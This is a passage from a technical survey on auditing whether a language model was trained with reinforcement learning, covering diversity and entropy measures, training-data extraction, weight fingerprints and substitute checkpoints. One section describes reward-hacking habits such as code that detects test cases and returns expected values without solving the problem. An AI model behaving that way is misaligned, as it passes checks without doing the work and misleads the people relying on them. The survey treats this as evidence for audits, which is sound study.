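| Instruct, after SFT | No | 0.105 | 0.276 | 0.141 |
| Instruct, after DPO | No | 0.141 | 0.225 | 0.096 |
| Instruct, final | Yes | 0.078 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| RL-Zero-Math | Yes | 0.154 | 0.543 | 0.393 |

Averaged over 15 tasks, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct. RLVR then restored 4% in Think and removed another 5% in Instruct. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. A diversity cutoff low enough to avoid flagging the base model would therefore flag Think after SFT, before any RL, and miss the RL-Zero models, whose only post-training was RL.

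The per-task figures give a rough estimate of how well the cutoff would work, with the eight checkpoints that had RLVR as positives, the other five as negatives, and low diversity as the sign of RL. On the eight tasks involving summarising, following instructions, writing stories or discussing values, the AUC is between 0.26 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing. If DPO also counts as RL, the range is 0.50 to 0.77. Six of the eight positives are RL-Zero models and all 13 checkpoints share one base, so these numbers could be quite different for another model family.

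RL-Zero may also have kept its diversity because RL changed it little. Its variants solved about 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues removed Think's reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so their figures for Think describe only the variety in its final answers.

High diversity doesn't show that a model had no RL either. Olmo 3's developers trained Instruct from the Think SFT checkpoint, and the further SFT on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. SFT after RL could have a similar effect. The result also depends on how diversity is measured. Between the base model and the final Think model, diversity of meaning on WritingPrompts fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

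Token probabilities give a similar picture. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use a quantity called the branching factor,

$$B = \exp(\bar H)$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy per token in natural-log units. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In one openly documented pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35. From there, DPO and the online algorithm PPO each lowered it to 2.17. RL's contribution was about a tenth the size of SFT's and identical to DPO's.

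RL does not necessarily lower entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows, on Qwen and Llama models, that the limits RL algorithms place on each update can raise or lower entropy.

### How large the shift would have to be

An absolute cutoff can work only if RL shifts the measurement by a lot compared with the spread among models that had no RL. Suppose scores in both groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, and RL lowers the average by $\delta$. Then

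$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{TPR at 1\% FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma} - 2.33\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76 but catches only 9% of RL-trained models at a 1% false positive rate. Catching 75% takes a shift of three standard deviations.

The measured shifts are smaller than either. On WritingPrompts, RLVR lowered diversity by 0.023 in Instruct and 0.006 in Think, while diversity across the four SFT and DPO checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.030. These figures imply AUCs of 0.71 and 0.56, respectively.

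Unrelated models should differ from one another more than four checkpoints that share a base. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of embedding distance in five instruction-tuned models from different developers. On WritingPrompts, the distances ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 0.52 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, with a standard deviation of 0.085. With that spread, a shift of 0.023 would give an AUC of about 0.58 and catch 2% of RL-trained models at a 1% false positive rate. This is a crude estimate, since the two papers used different embedding models and sampling temperatures, and some of the five models may have had RL.

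The most relevant comparison would put many unrelated base models through the same prompts, and the search found no study that did so. The nearest is a set of Llama models that Yang and colleagues tested on science and mathematics questions:

| Model | Branching factor |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 |
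| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 |

The two base models differ by as much as all post-training changes the 8B model, so the larger base model is indistinguishable from the smaller Instruct model. DeepSeek produced the model with the lowest value in the table by SFT on R1's outputs.

Yang and colleagues ran this test at a temperature of 0.6, which reduces the differences. On other tasks at a temperature of 1, base models typically had two to five times the branching factor of their aligned versions. An auditor can therefore probably tell a base model from a post-trained one with suitable prompts, but that doesn't show whether the post-training included RL.

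### Effects of the prompt format

The same model's outputs can look narrow or varied depending on the prompt. A chat template is the fixed text, including role markers, that wraps each message to a chat model. Yun and colleagues gave models the same instructions with and without the template. On a story-completion task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's diversity was 0.20 with the template and 0.38 without it. This difference is about eight times the largest shift from RL measured on Olmo 3's stories. Replacing the role markers with meaningless ones recovered only a little diversity, so the layout seems to matter. But on a task that asks for a sentence containing given words, the same model was slightly more varied with the template.

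*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fourteen models' metaphors for time. Most answers called time a river or a weaver when templates were used, but without them the answers also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

An auditor who compares a chat model in its template with a base model in plain text would therefore measure the effects of both the template and the training. If the interface always adds the template, the auditor can't separate the two.

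Switching off a model's visible reasoning can also change the result. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that this does not restore diversity, but in their per-task figures the final Think model's score rises from 0.16 to 0.32 on one summarisation task. Response length also affects token-level measures, because the branching factor usually falls as a response goes on. A model that reasons at length will have a lower average than one that answers at once, so the auditor should compare models at the same token position in their responses.

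### Entropy on the model's own text

A model can also serve as its own baseline. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had instruction-tuned models read their own and other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Each of the five models in the main comparison had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not have this gap.

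This avoids an absolute cutoff and needs only token probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, but it doesn't isolate RL. In the 32B version of Olmo 3, the gap was essentially absent in the base model and appeared after SFT, but only for text in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to other positions, and RLVR widened it further. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that a model therefore doesn't need to learn from its own samples to show the gap. The gap also grows with model size, from almost nothing at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 natural-log units at about 70 billion, so a small model without it could easily have had RL.

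### Training questions that the model recites

Developers usually introduce the chat template during post-training, so an auditor can use it to prompt for post-training data. If the auditor gives the model only the opening of the template, with no question, the model will generate a question, which may be one from its training data.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, whose developers ran PPO directly on a Qwen2.5 base model and published the training questions. Sampling the model 100,000 times recovered some of those questions word for word. In one example, the model wrote out a polynomial division problem from the training set and solved it correctly. The paper does not report how many of the samples were exact matches.

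The result is surprising because the RL objective rewards answers, not questions. Barbero and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but they found that many training questions became more likely after RL, some rising in probability from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

An auditor with only the final model could repeat the sampling but not the rest of the experiment. The auditor would need the published training set to distinguish a recited question from any other plausible mathematics problem, and the base model to tell whether the question's probability rose during training. Benchmark owners can search the samples for their own problems, but a match would address whether those problems were used in training, not whether the model had any RL.

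Even the rise in probability may not be specific to the training questions. Similar questions outside the set might also have become more probable, since RL on mathematics could make a model better at predicting mathematical text in general. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers some support for this. During RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's entropy on the prompt text fell, more so for competition mathematics than for instruction-following prompts.

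A recited question also doesn't show which training method used it. Barbero and colleagues used the same technique to extract SFT data from OLMo 2 13B. They report that the model was much more likely to reproduce a post-training example if similar ones also occurred in pretraining or mid-training. A student model can also learn questions through distillation, if its teacher recites its own training questions.

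The RL dataset contained questions and final answers but no worked solutions. A developer could use the same dataset for RL or for rejection sampling, which is a form of SFT, so its format alone doesn't establish that a model had any RL.

The method requires control over the exact tokens the model receives, which is possible with open weights but not through most commercial interfaces. It also requires a way to match text that tolerates small differences. In one SFT example from OLMo 2, the recited problem differed from the original mainly in its wrong multiple-choice options. An edit-distance measure gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual 0.9 threshold for memorisation, while comparing embeddings gave 0.99.

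### Habits that a reward would explain

RL with an automatic checker could lead a model to put every final answer in a box, reason for thousands of tokens about an easy question, switch languages halfway through its reasoning, or write code that detects the test cases and returns the expected values without solving the problem. The checker must be able to locate the answer, but the score may not depend on length, language or method as long as the answer passes.

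How strongly such a habit suggests RL depends on how common it is among models without RL. Suppose 60% of RL-trained models have it, compared with 5% of models trained only on human-written examples. Finding the habit then multiplies the odds of RL by 12. If the realistic alternative is a model distilled from an RL-trained one, and 50% of those have the habit, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Nobody seems to have measured these rates.

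SFT copies at least some traits that people associate with RL. Before any RL, Olmo 3's Think model had learned from R1's and QwQ's traces to reason at length, and it solved 92% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% after DPO and RLVR. The R1-distilled Llama models also had lower branching factors than the Instruct models from the first tokens onward, so they had copied more than the length of their teacher's outputs.

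These results do not cover odd reasoning language or grader exploits. Still, SFT trains on those tokens like any others, so a student will tend to reproduce them if they are in its data. Filtering might remove mixed languages. It is less likely to remove grader exploits, because a developer who filters with an automatic check will keep the exploits that pass it.

Grader exploits are probably the most informative habit on the list, since people rarely write them into example answers and they make sense only as ways to pass a particular check. Finding one is evidence that an automatic check selected outputs at some point in the model's history. That could have happened through RL on this model, rejection sampling, or either one applied to a teacher model. An exploit may therefore be better evidence of what the reward favoured than of whether the model itself had RL.

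The type of reward might also affect which tasks lose diversity. Karouzos and colleagues argue that it predicts how much diversity survives. The RL-Zero model trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while the one trained on code kept 88%. Their per-task figures make this prediction seem less reliable. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, diversity was 0.32 for the base model and 0.18 for the code model, but 0.31 for a later code model trained for more steps. An auditor could not infer the reward from a pattern that differs so much between two versions of the same model.

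All of these checks work with sampled text alone, although many need an interface that shows the model's reasoning.

### Statistics of the final weights

As far as the search could establish, no one has demonstrated a test that distinguishes RL from SFT using only a model's final weights. A large part of the problem is that RL usually leaves most of the stored values unchanged. Any summary of the final weights will therefore mostly reflect pretraining, which differs between developers.

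Chen and colleagues cite a finding that a rank-1 approximation of the RLVR weight change keeps most of the improvement. An auditor without the starting matrix would have to find that single direction among the thousands already there.

If the starting checkpoint is available, the direction of the weight change can help distinguish online RL from SFT. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared SFT with two variants that use rewards to drop or reweight wrong answers. All three changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. Online GRPO moved the weights in a direction almost at right angles to SFT's.

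That contrast may not be specific to RL, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. SFT on different text might give the same result. The GRPO figure also comes from a single learning rate and random seed. In any case, an auditor without the starting weights can't compute the change at all.

A newer idea is to have a language model analyse the weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three pairs of small Gemma models. In each pair, one was fine-tuned to be honest and the other to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with the user. Claude could analyse the weights in Python but couldn't run the models, and it picked the sycophantic one in all six attempts. In the study Kundu was replicating, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in all four of its attempts.

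Six out of six is less conclusive than it looks, because the six attempts covered only three pairs of models. If the two attempts on each pair tend to agree, guessing would produce this result up to one time in eight. Claude also had an easier task than an auditor would, since it was given both models and only had to choose between them, while an auditor has only the finished model.

In the same study, Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models, one at a time, and asked what language each was trained on. One was trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters, and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right for one of the three models. "English" is a reasonable guess for an unknown language model, and "yes" would be an equally reasonable guess about whether a current reasoning model had RL. A reader could therefore score well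 on the RL question without finding any trace of RL in the weights.

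## Finding or building a substitute for the missing checkpoint

An auditor without the pre-RL checkpoint may still be able to compare the final model with a close substitute for that checkpoint. The five options below are in the order it makes sense to try them, because the later ones usually take more work or match the true checkpoint less well.

| Substitute | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
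| A starting model that the developer names | Access to that model |
| A starting model identified by a fingerprint | Usually the weights of the final model and of the candidates |
| Another model from the same family | Access to that model |
| A base-like model made by further training the final one | The final weights, ordinary text and some computing power |
| Shadow models that the auditor trains with and without RL | A public starting model, suitable prompts and enough computing power for RL |

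Fingerprints identify a model's family very reliably, but a literature search found no measurement of how often they identify the exact checkpoint from which RL began. The search also found no response-by-response comparison of a base-like substitute with the true checkpoint.

### How a substitute distorts the measurement

Write $\pi$ for the final model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the true pre-RL checkpoint and $\tilde\pi$ for the substitute. For any output, $\log(\pi/\tilde\pi)$ equals $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\tilde\pi)$. Averaging over the final model's outputs gives

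$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\tilde\pi}\right]$$

The auditor measures the left side. On the right, the KL divergence is the shift that RL caused, and the expectation is the error from using the substitute.

Suppose RL moved the model by 0.05 nats (natural-log units) per token and the substitute checkpoint adds an error of 0.20. The auditor then measures 0.25, five times the true shift. Drawing more samples makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

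The error can also be negative, because it is an average over the final model's outputs and not a KL divergence. It is negative when the substitute gives those outputs more probability than the true checkpoint did, as a related model that has also had RL might. In the toy model from the opening section, RL moved the probabilities of four responses from 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, a divergence of 0.56 nats. Against a substitute with probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, the divergence is only 0.12 nats. A small divergence from a substitute is therefore as inconclusive about RL as a large one.

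The auditor can't calculate the error, since it depends on the missing checkpoint. Prompt-level tests can partly avoid this problem because they compare prompts with one another. Suppose the true shift is 0.08 on the suspect prompts and 0.05 on control prompts, and the error is 0.20 on both. The auditor measures 0.28 and 0.25, and the difference of 0.03 is correct. But if the error were 0.23 on the control prompts, the difference would disappear. A model-level test that relies on the total shift can't subtract out the error this way, so it needs a much better substitute.

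### A starting model that the developer names

Developers who build on a public model often have to disclose its family, but a family name can cover several checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For three of them (OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B), the developers released a checkpoint after each post-training stage. For Qwen3 8B, the paper lists only the base and final models.

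Even with every checkpoint available, the auditor needs to know the order of the training stages. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so its pre-RL checkpoint is the one saved after DPO (if DPO does not count as RL). Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order. Its pre-RL checkpoint is the one saved after SFT, and the auditor should compare it with the one saved right after RL, because the final model also includes the two later stages.

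An auditor with both sets of weights can check the developer's statement by counting the stored values that are identical in both. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL usually leaves most values unchanged, while ordinary SFT does not. If most of the final model's values exactly match the named checkpoint's, the two models are almost certainly closely related, with only small updates between them. A low count doesn't show that the developer named the wrong model, since an undisclosed SFT stage could also have changed most of the values.

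### Identifying the starting model from its weights

A fingerprint can help identify the starting model if the developer doesn't name one or the auditor doubts the one named. A fingerprint is a property that survives further training and differs between unrelated models.

*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) matches up the weight matrices of two models and scores their similarity. It correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs in a test covering six kinds of post-training. The computation took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Finding no false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is low enough to produce a short list of candidates.

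In *SeedPrints*, Tong and colleagues trace a model to its random initialisation using a fingerprint. They report that this fingerprint persists through pretraining and later adaptation. It is useful for establishing ancestry, but it is a poor guide to which checkpoint RL started from, because a base model and its descendants all carry it.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran into this problem when they tested existing fingerprints on over 110 pairs of open models. The fingerprints gave a base model and its post-trained versions similarity scores close to 1, however much post-training had taken place. Their own measure, subspace alignment, separates such models better. It works as follows:

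1. For each weight matrix, find the 256 directions in which its output is strongest.
2. Measure how closely these directions line up with those of the same matrix in the other model, and average the three worst alignments.
3. For each type of matrix, average the three layers with the lowest scores, then average over the types.

A score of 1 means the directions are identical. The table compares this score with Zeng and colleagues' fingerprint. Alpaca is a public set of instructions and responses.

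| Pair of models | Zeng and colleagues' fingerprint | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after SFT on 10% of Alpaca | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after SFT on all of Alpaca | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its official Instruct version | 0.998 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and its official Instruct version | 0.999 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B and its official Thinking version | 0.998 | 0.184 |

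An auditor could use the older fingerprint to identify the model family, then compute subspace alignment with every public checkpoint in it and choose the closest. This seems reasonable, but Chen, Shang and Liu tested pairs whose relationship they already knew and did not try to pick a parent from several candidates. A high score also doesn't prove direct descent, because two models each trained from the same base with light SFT would be close to each other even though neither came from the other.

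They also compared three training methods that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same data. PPO mainly changed the query matrices in the attention layers. RAFT, a form of rejection sampling that fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring responses, had a larger effect on the feed-forward layers, while DPO changed little anywhere. The difference between PPO and RAFT could help an auditor, because counting unchanged weights cannot distinguish rejection sampling from RL. But the comparison appears to rest on one model per method, and measuring the difference requires the starting weights, so an auditor can use it only after finding the right checkpoint.

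### Identifying it from behaviour

Some fingerprints use a model's internal activations instead of its weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusal vectors, the directions in a model's activations that are associated with refusing a request. It compared 76 modified models with six base families and picked the right family every time. For eight independently trained models, the average similarity between pairs was below 0.01 in absolute value. The identification test always chose the best match among the six families, so this result doesn't show how the method would handle a model from another family.

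An auditor who can only exchange text with the final model has weaker tools. One is to search a public base model for unusual prompts that trigger a particular response, then try them on the final model. *SRAF* (2025) reports how often such prompts still work after further training. Optimising the prompts on several related models raised the success rate from 0.14 to 0.31 on Vicuna, an SFT descendant, and from 0.34 to 0.46 on a model trained with DPO. Optimising them over several chat templates raised it from 0.08 to 0.60 on a heavily modified Chinese version of Llama. If unrelated models almost never respond to the triggers, a few successes would be strong evidence of shared ancestry. Failures are only weak evidence against it, because later training often removes the response.

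The base model's owner may also have planted a mark on purpose. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark that the owner reads from the model's answers. Nearly all of its coded bits survived instruction tuning on three public datasets. This method works only if the owner planted a mark before releasing the model and will help to read it.

None of these methods can supply a checkpoint that the developer kept private. If the developer ran private SFT before RL, a fingerprint identifies only the public base model.

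### Relatives of the missing checkpoint

If the starting model is private, the auditor could use an earlier version, a version of a different size, or another model the developer made from the same base.

An earlier version of a model can differ substantially from the later one. Chen, Shang and Liu compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 using a score that tracks how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. The average score was 0.479, between the averages for unrelated models and for different sizes in one series. The two generations share a developer and parts of their design, but they differ in architecture and pretraining data. If they also split text into different tokens, the auditor can't compare their probabilities token by token.

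A base model of a different size is not a safe substitute either, because Yang and colleagues found that two sizes of Llama base model differed by as much as post-training changed the smaller one.

Even a sibling from the same base, which seems the best choice of the three, can introduce an error far larger than the effect of RL. Suppose an auditor of Olmo 3's final Think model lacked its pre-RL checkpoint and used the Instruct model from the equivalent stage, after DPO. In Karouzos and colleagues' figures for school mathematics, that substitute has a diversity of 0.141 and the final Think model 0.051, so RL would appear to have lowered diversity by 0.090. The true checkpoint's diversity was 0.052, so RLVR actually lowered it by 0.001. The substitute had the same base, size, developer and types of training as the true checkpoint, but different SFT data.

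### Rebuilding a base-like model from the final one

Another approach is to train the final model on ordinary text until it behaves like a base model again. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early reason to think this could work. It found that when aligned models were fine-tuned further, their aligned behaviour faded quickly at first and they moved back towards their pretraining distribution. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

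Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a model as a compressor of several datasets at once. In their idealised theory, training on new data changes the model's KL divergence from each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times the size of the alignment data, the new training would change the model's fit to the alignment data 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

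"Language Models Resist Alignment" defines "inverse alignment" as returning an aligned model to within a small distance of its starting point, using far less data than the alignment did. It measures distance by compression rate, which depends on the average probability the model gives to a set of texts. An auditor needs a stricter standard. Suppose half the texts in a dataset continue with X and half with Y. A model that gives X 80% and Y 20% compresses the dataset as well as one that gives X 20% and Y 80%, but the KL divergence between them is 0.83 nats.

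The best-known attempt to rebuild a base model is Jack Morris's work on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025 without its base version. Morris, then a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, reasoned that a small update might be enough if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights. According to Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-base* page, he trained a rank-16 LoRA correction on the feed-forward parts of three layers, amounting to 0.3% of the model's parameters. He trained it for 1,500 steps, each on 16 samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that this took four days on eight H200 GPUs.

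The rebuilt model continues arbitrary text and no longer reasons step by step by default, but traces of post-training remain. It sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt is laid out as a conversation, and it can still do reasoning tasks in the original chat template, though somewhat less well. Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's "distribution with some error", not its weights.

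Neither the model's page nor VentureBeat reports a measurement of that error, which would require OpenAI's unreleased base model. There is also reason to expect a large error where an auditor would care most. Training on FineWeb moves the model towards web text, whatever OpenAI's pretraining mixture contained. VentureBeat reports that critics thought the gpt-oss models had trained heavily on synthetic data. If so, the original base model might already have been more fluent in step-by-step mathematics than the rebuilt one. An auditor who compared the final model with the rebuilt one would then attribute to RL some habits that came from pretraining.

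A rebuilt base is also the wrong target if the developer ran SFT before RL. The auditor wants a model that has had SFT but not RL, and training on web text weakens the effects of both.

Anyone could test the method on a model whose earlier checkpoints are public, such as Olmo 3, by measuring the KL divergence between the rebuilt base and the real one. Morris planned to extend his work to instruction-tuned models such as Qwen's, which would allow the same comparison where the base is public. Until someone reports the result of such a comparison, a rebuilt base is more useful for generating hypotheses than for measuring how much RL changed a model.

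Recovering the original weights exactly would be harder still. One final model isn't enough, because many combinations of starting weights and updates add up to the same final weights. In principle, several models could be enough if the developer made each one by adding a low-rank update to the same hidden checkpoint. The auditor could then look for one set of weights that differs from each model's weights by a low-rank matrix.

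### Shadow models

A shadow model is one that the auditor trains so that its training history is known exactly. To test whether the final model was trained with RL, the auditor could train one copy of a public starting model with RL and others with SFT or rejection sampling, then see which copy the final model resembles most. No one seems to have measured how accurate this method is, and the auditor would still need error rates from a wider range of control models.

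To test whether particular prompts were used in RL, an outside auditor can run RL on a shadow model with chosen prompts. This provides labelled prompts for training Liu and colleagues' DIBA classifier, but DIBA still needs the pre-RL checkpoint of the model under test. Liu and colleagues report that one full run took about 18 hours on four H100 GPUs.

When Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on a 3B model and applied it to a 7B model, or the reverse, its performance was relatively stable as long as both models were trained with the same RL algorithm. This is a little surprising for DAPO, because drift went in opposite directions in the 3B and 7B runs. The classifier may have relied mostly on success rates when applied to the other size.

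Classifiers transferred much less well between algorithms. One trained on GRPO models did considerably worse on DAPO models, and vice versa, especially at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Classifiers trained on DAPO models often transferred better than those trained on GRPO models. An auditor who doesn't know which algorithm was used should train shadow models with more than one and see whether the conclusion changes.

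To test the effect of the shadow data, Liu and colleagues used two sets, each with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The easy set, where DIBA separates members from non-members more easily, came from the MATH training data. The hard set contained paraphrased MATH problems. RL improved the model's performance on members much more than on non-members in the easy set, while more of the improvement carried over to non-members in the hard set. The table shows the success rate on members minus the rate on non-members.

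| Run | Easy set, start | Easy set, end | Hard set, start | Hard set, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.115 | 0.320 | 0.004 | 0.106 |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.162 | 0.433 | 0.009 | 0.281 |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.032 | 0.328 | −0.005 | 0.133 |
| DAPO, 7B | 0.097 | 0.375 | 0.014 | 0.236 |

A classifier trained on the hard set transferred relatively well to easier targets, but one trained on the easy set did so much less reliably to harder ones. Liu and colleagues infer that training on easy data teaches a classifier to rely on large gaps in success rate, so it fails when the gaps are smaller. They suggest using hard shadow data when the target's behaviour is unknown, and report that an AUC above 0.7 is possible with carefully chosen data and a suitable RL recipe. They call the analysis exploratory because they did not train repeated shadow models.

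The start columns show that, on the easy set, the models already did better on members than on non-members when training began, by up to 0.162. With 1,000 prompts on each side, gaps of 0.1 or more are unlikely to be chance. A classifier could therefore have learned that members are easier problems, which may explain part of the result. This shortcut would help on this set but fail on a well-matched one. The hard set had almost no gap at the start, which is another reason to prefer it. Auditors who build shadow data should check this gap before they begin.

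Liu and colleagues assume that the auditor has the exact starting model or a near-equivalent. These transfer experiments change how the classifier was trained but not which reference it uses, so they don't show how DIBA would perform with the wrong reference.

In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed that auditors can only get text from the final model, and estimated its token probabilities with shadow-trained proxy models. Proxies trained with DAPO gave results clearly above chance. With GRPO-trained proxies, DIBA detected fewer than 1% of training prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

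### Starting points that are not free of RL

The true pre-RL checkpoint may have been trained on the outputs of RL-trained models. *Position* (2025) counts mid-training as part of pretraining, so under its definition a model mid-trained on millions of solutions from an RL-trained model is still a base model.

Few recent base models are likely to be free of text generated by earlier language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as the last one not trained on such text. This is hard to verify because developers seldom publish their pretraining data. Even if it is true, using a model that old as a reference would introduce a far larger error than the one it was meant to avoid.

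Even if a model was mid-trained on RL-generated text, comparing it with the checkpoint saved just before RL still shows what the RL stage changed. The difference may be small because the model had already picked up some of the same habits by imitation. An auditor who wants to know whether those habits originally came from RL, on this model or another, would need a checkpoint from before the mid-training.

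RL can also begin before pretraining ends, though it is unreliable that early. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens and ran GRPO on checkpoints saved along the way. GRPO raised the 4-billion-token checkpoint's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, with one attempt per problem. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported results exclude those runs.

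Bansal and colleagues ran RL on copies of these checkpoints and left pretraining unchanged. They cite other researchers who build RL into pretraining, for example by having the model write its reasoning before it predicts the next token. If a developer does this, the released base model has already had RL. Only an earlier pretraining checkpoint would be free of it, and a comparison with that checkpoint would also reflect everything the model learned from the rest of its pretraining data.

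Some training recipes have no checkpoint between SFT and RL. Bansal and colleagues computed an SFT update and an RL update at every step and averaged the two. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one example solution per problem, although pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone. A developer who trained this way could release every checkpoint, and an auditor would still have none from after SFT but before RL.

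### How the choice of checkpoint changes the question

| Compared with | What the difference includes |
|---|---|
| An early pretraining checkpoint | The rest of pretraining and all post-training |
| The base model | All post-training |
| The checkpoint saved just before RL | RL and any later training |
| Another developer's post-trained model | Only the training that the later developer added |

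Using the base model instead of the SFT checkpoint as the substitute can reverse the conclusion about RL's effect. When Bansal and colleagues ran SFT and then RL, pass@1 on GSM8K rose at both stages, while pass@32 rose substantially during SFT and then fell slightly during RL. An auditor with the SFT checkpoint would conclude that RL had made the model more reliable but slightly less likely to solve a problem in 32 attempts. An auditor with only the base model would see both measures rise and might credit RL with the pass@32 gain that came from SFT.

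SFT's side effects can mislead an auditor in the same way. On six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics, SFT lowered average performance by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL applied directly to the base model left it almost unchanged. If the final model was trained with both, an auditor comparing it with the base model could mistakenly attribute the loss to RL.

When Bansal and colleagues ran RL directly on the base model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. They conclude that RL narrows a model's abilities only when it follows SFT, but the data doesn't support a claim that strong. Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the RL-trained model at tens or hundreds of attempts, so 32 may be too few to see this. Part of the gain may also reflect formatting, because the base models had eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models had none and had learned the expected format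 through RL.

The last row of the table describes DIBA's own experiments, which started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already post-trained. The comparison isolates the RL that Liu and colleagues added, but it can't show whether Alibaba had used RL earlier. *INFUSER* (2026) avoided instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because their private post-training involved large-scale SFT, RL, distillation or some combination, which makes later changes hard to attribute. It used Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint instead, because the developers had published its training recipe and data. An auditor who compares a final model with an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model and finds almost no change can conclude that the later developer added little, but not that the model is free of RL.

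## When RL is designed to keep outputs diverse

Min-kNN Distance and several of the possible model-level signs depend on RL making a model's responses less varied. Developers usually want to avoid this, since RL has little to learn from a model that gives only one kind of answer, and researchers have published many methods to prevent it. An auditor may find no loss of variety in a model trained with these methods. Prompt-level tests have still worked on models trained with DAPO, one of the best-known. A literature search found no experiment on whether an auditor can detect RL from the final model alone when it was trained with any of these methods.

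### Why ordinary RL narrows outputs

Suppose one model gives each of two correct answers 45% of the time, and another gives a single correct answer 90% of the time. Both get the same average score from a 0/1 reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this RLVR's "indifference to diversity". It studies diversity collapse with the KL penalty set to zero, which isolates the collapse caused by maximising the reward. That objective gives no extra reward for keeping the second answer, so anything that favours the first can eventually eliminate it.

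As earlier sections described, RL can make outputs less diverse because likely answers have a head start and random sampling error builds up. Huang and colleagues found that entropy fell less when the algorithm scored each response relative to others, as GRPO does, although training rewards ended up similar. They attribute the smaller drop to less noisy updates.

Whether rewarding a token raises or lowers entropy depends on how likely the token was. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate rule in which rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's surprise, $-\ln p$, is below the current entropy, and raises it if the surprise is above. Penalising the token has the opposite effect. For example, three possible tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats. The first has a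 surprise of 0.36, so rewarding it lowers entropy, while the second has a surprise of 1.61, so rewarding it raises entropy. But the model samples the first token 70% of the time, so that token will receive most of the rewards if all three are equally good.

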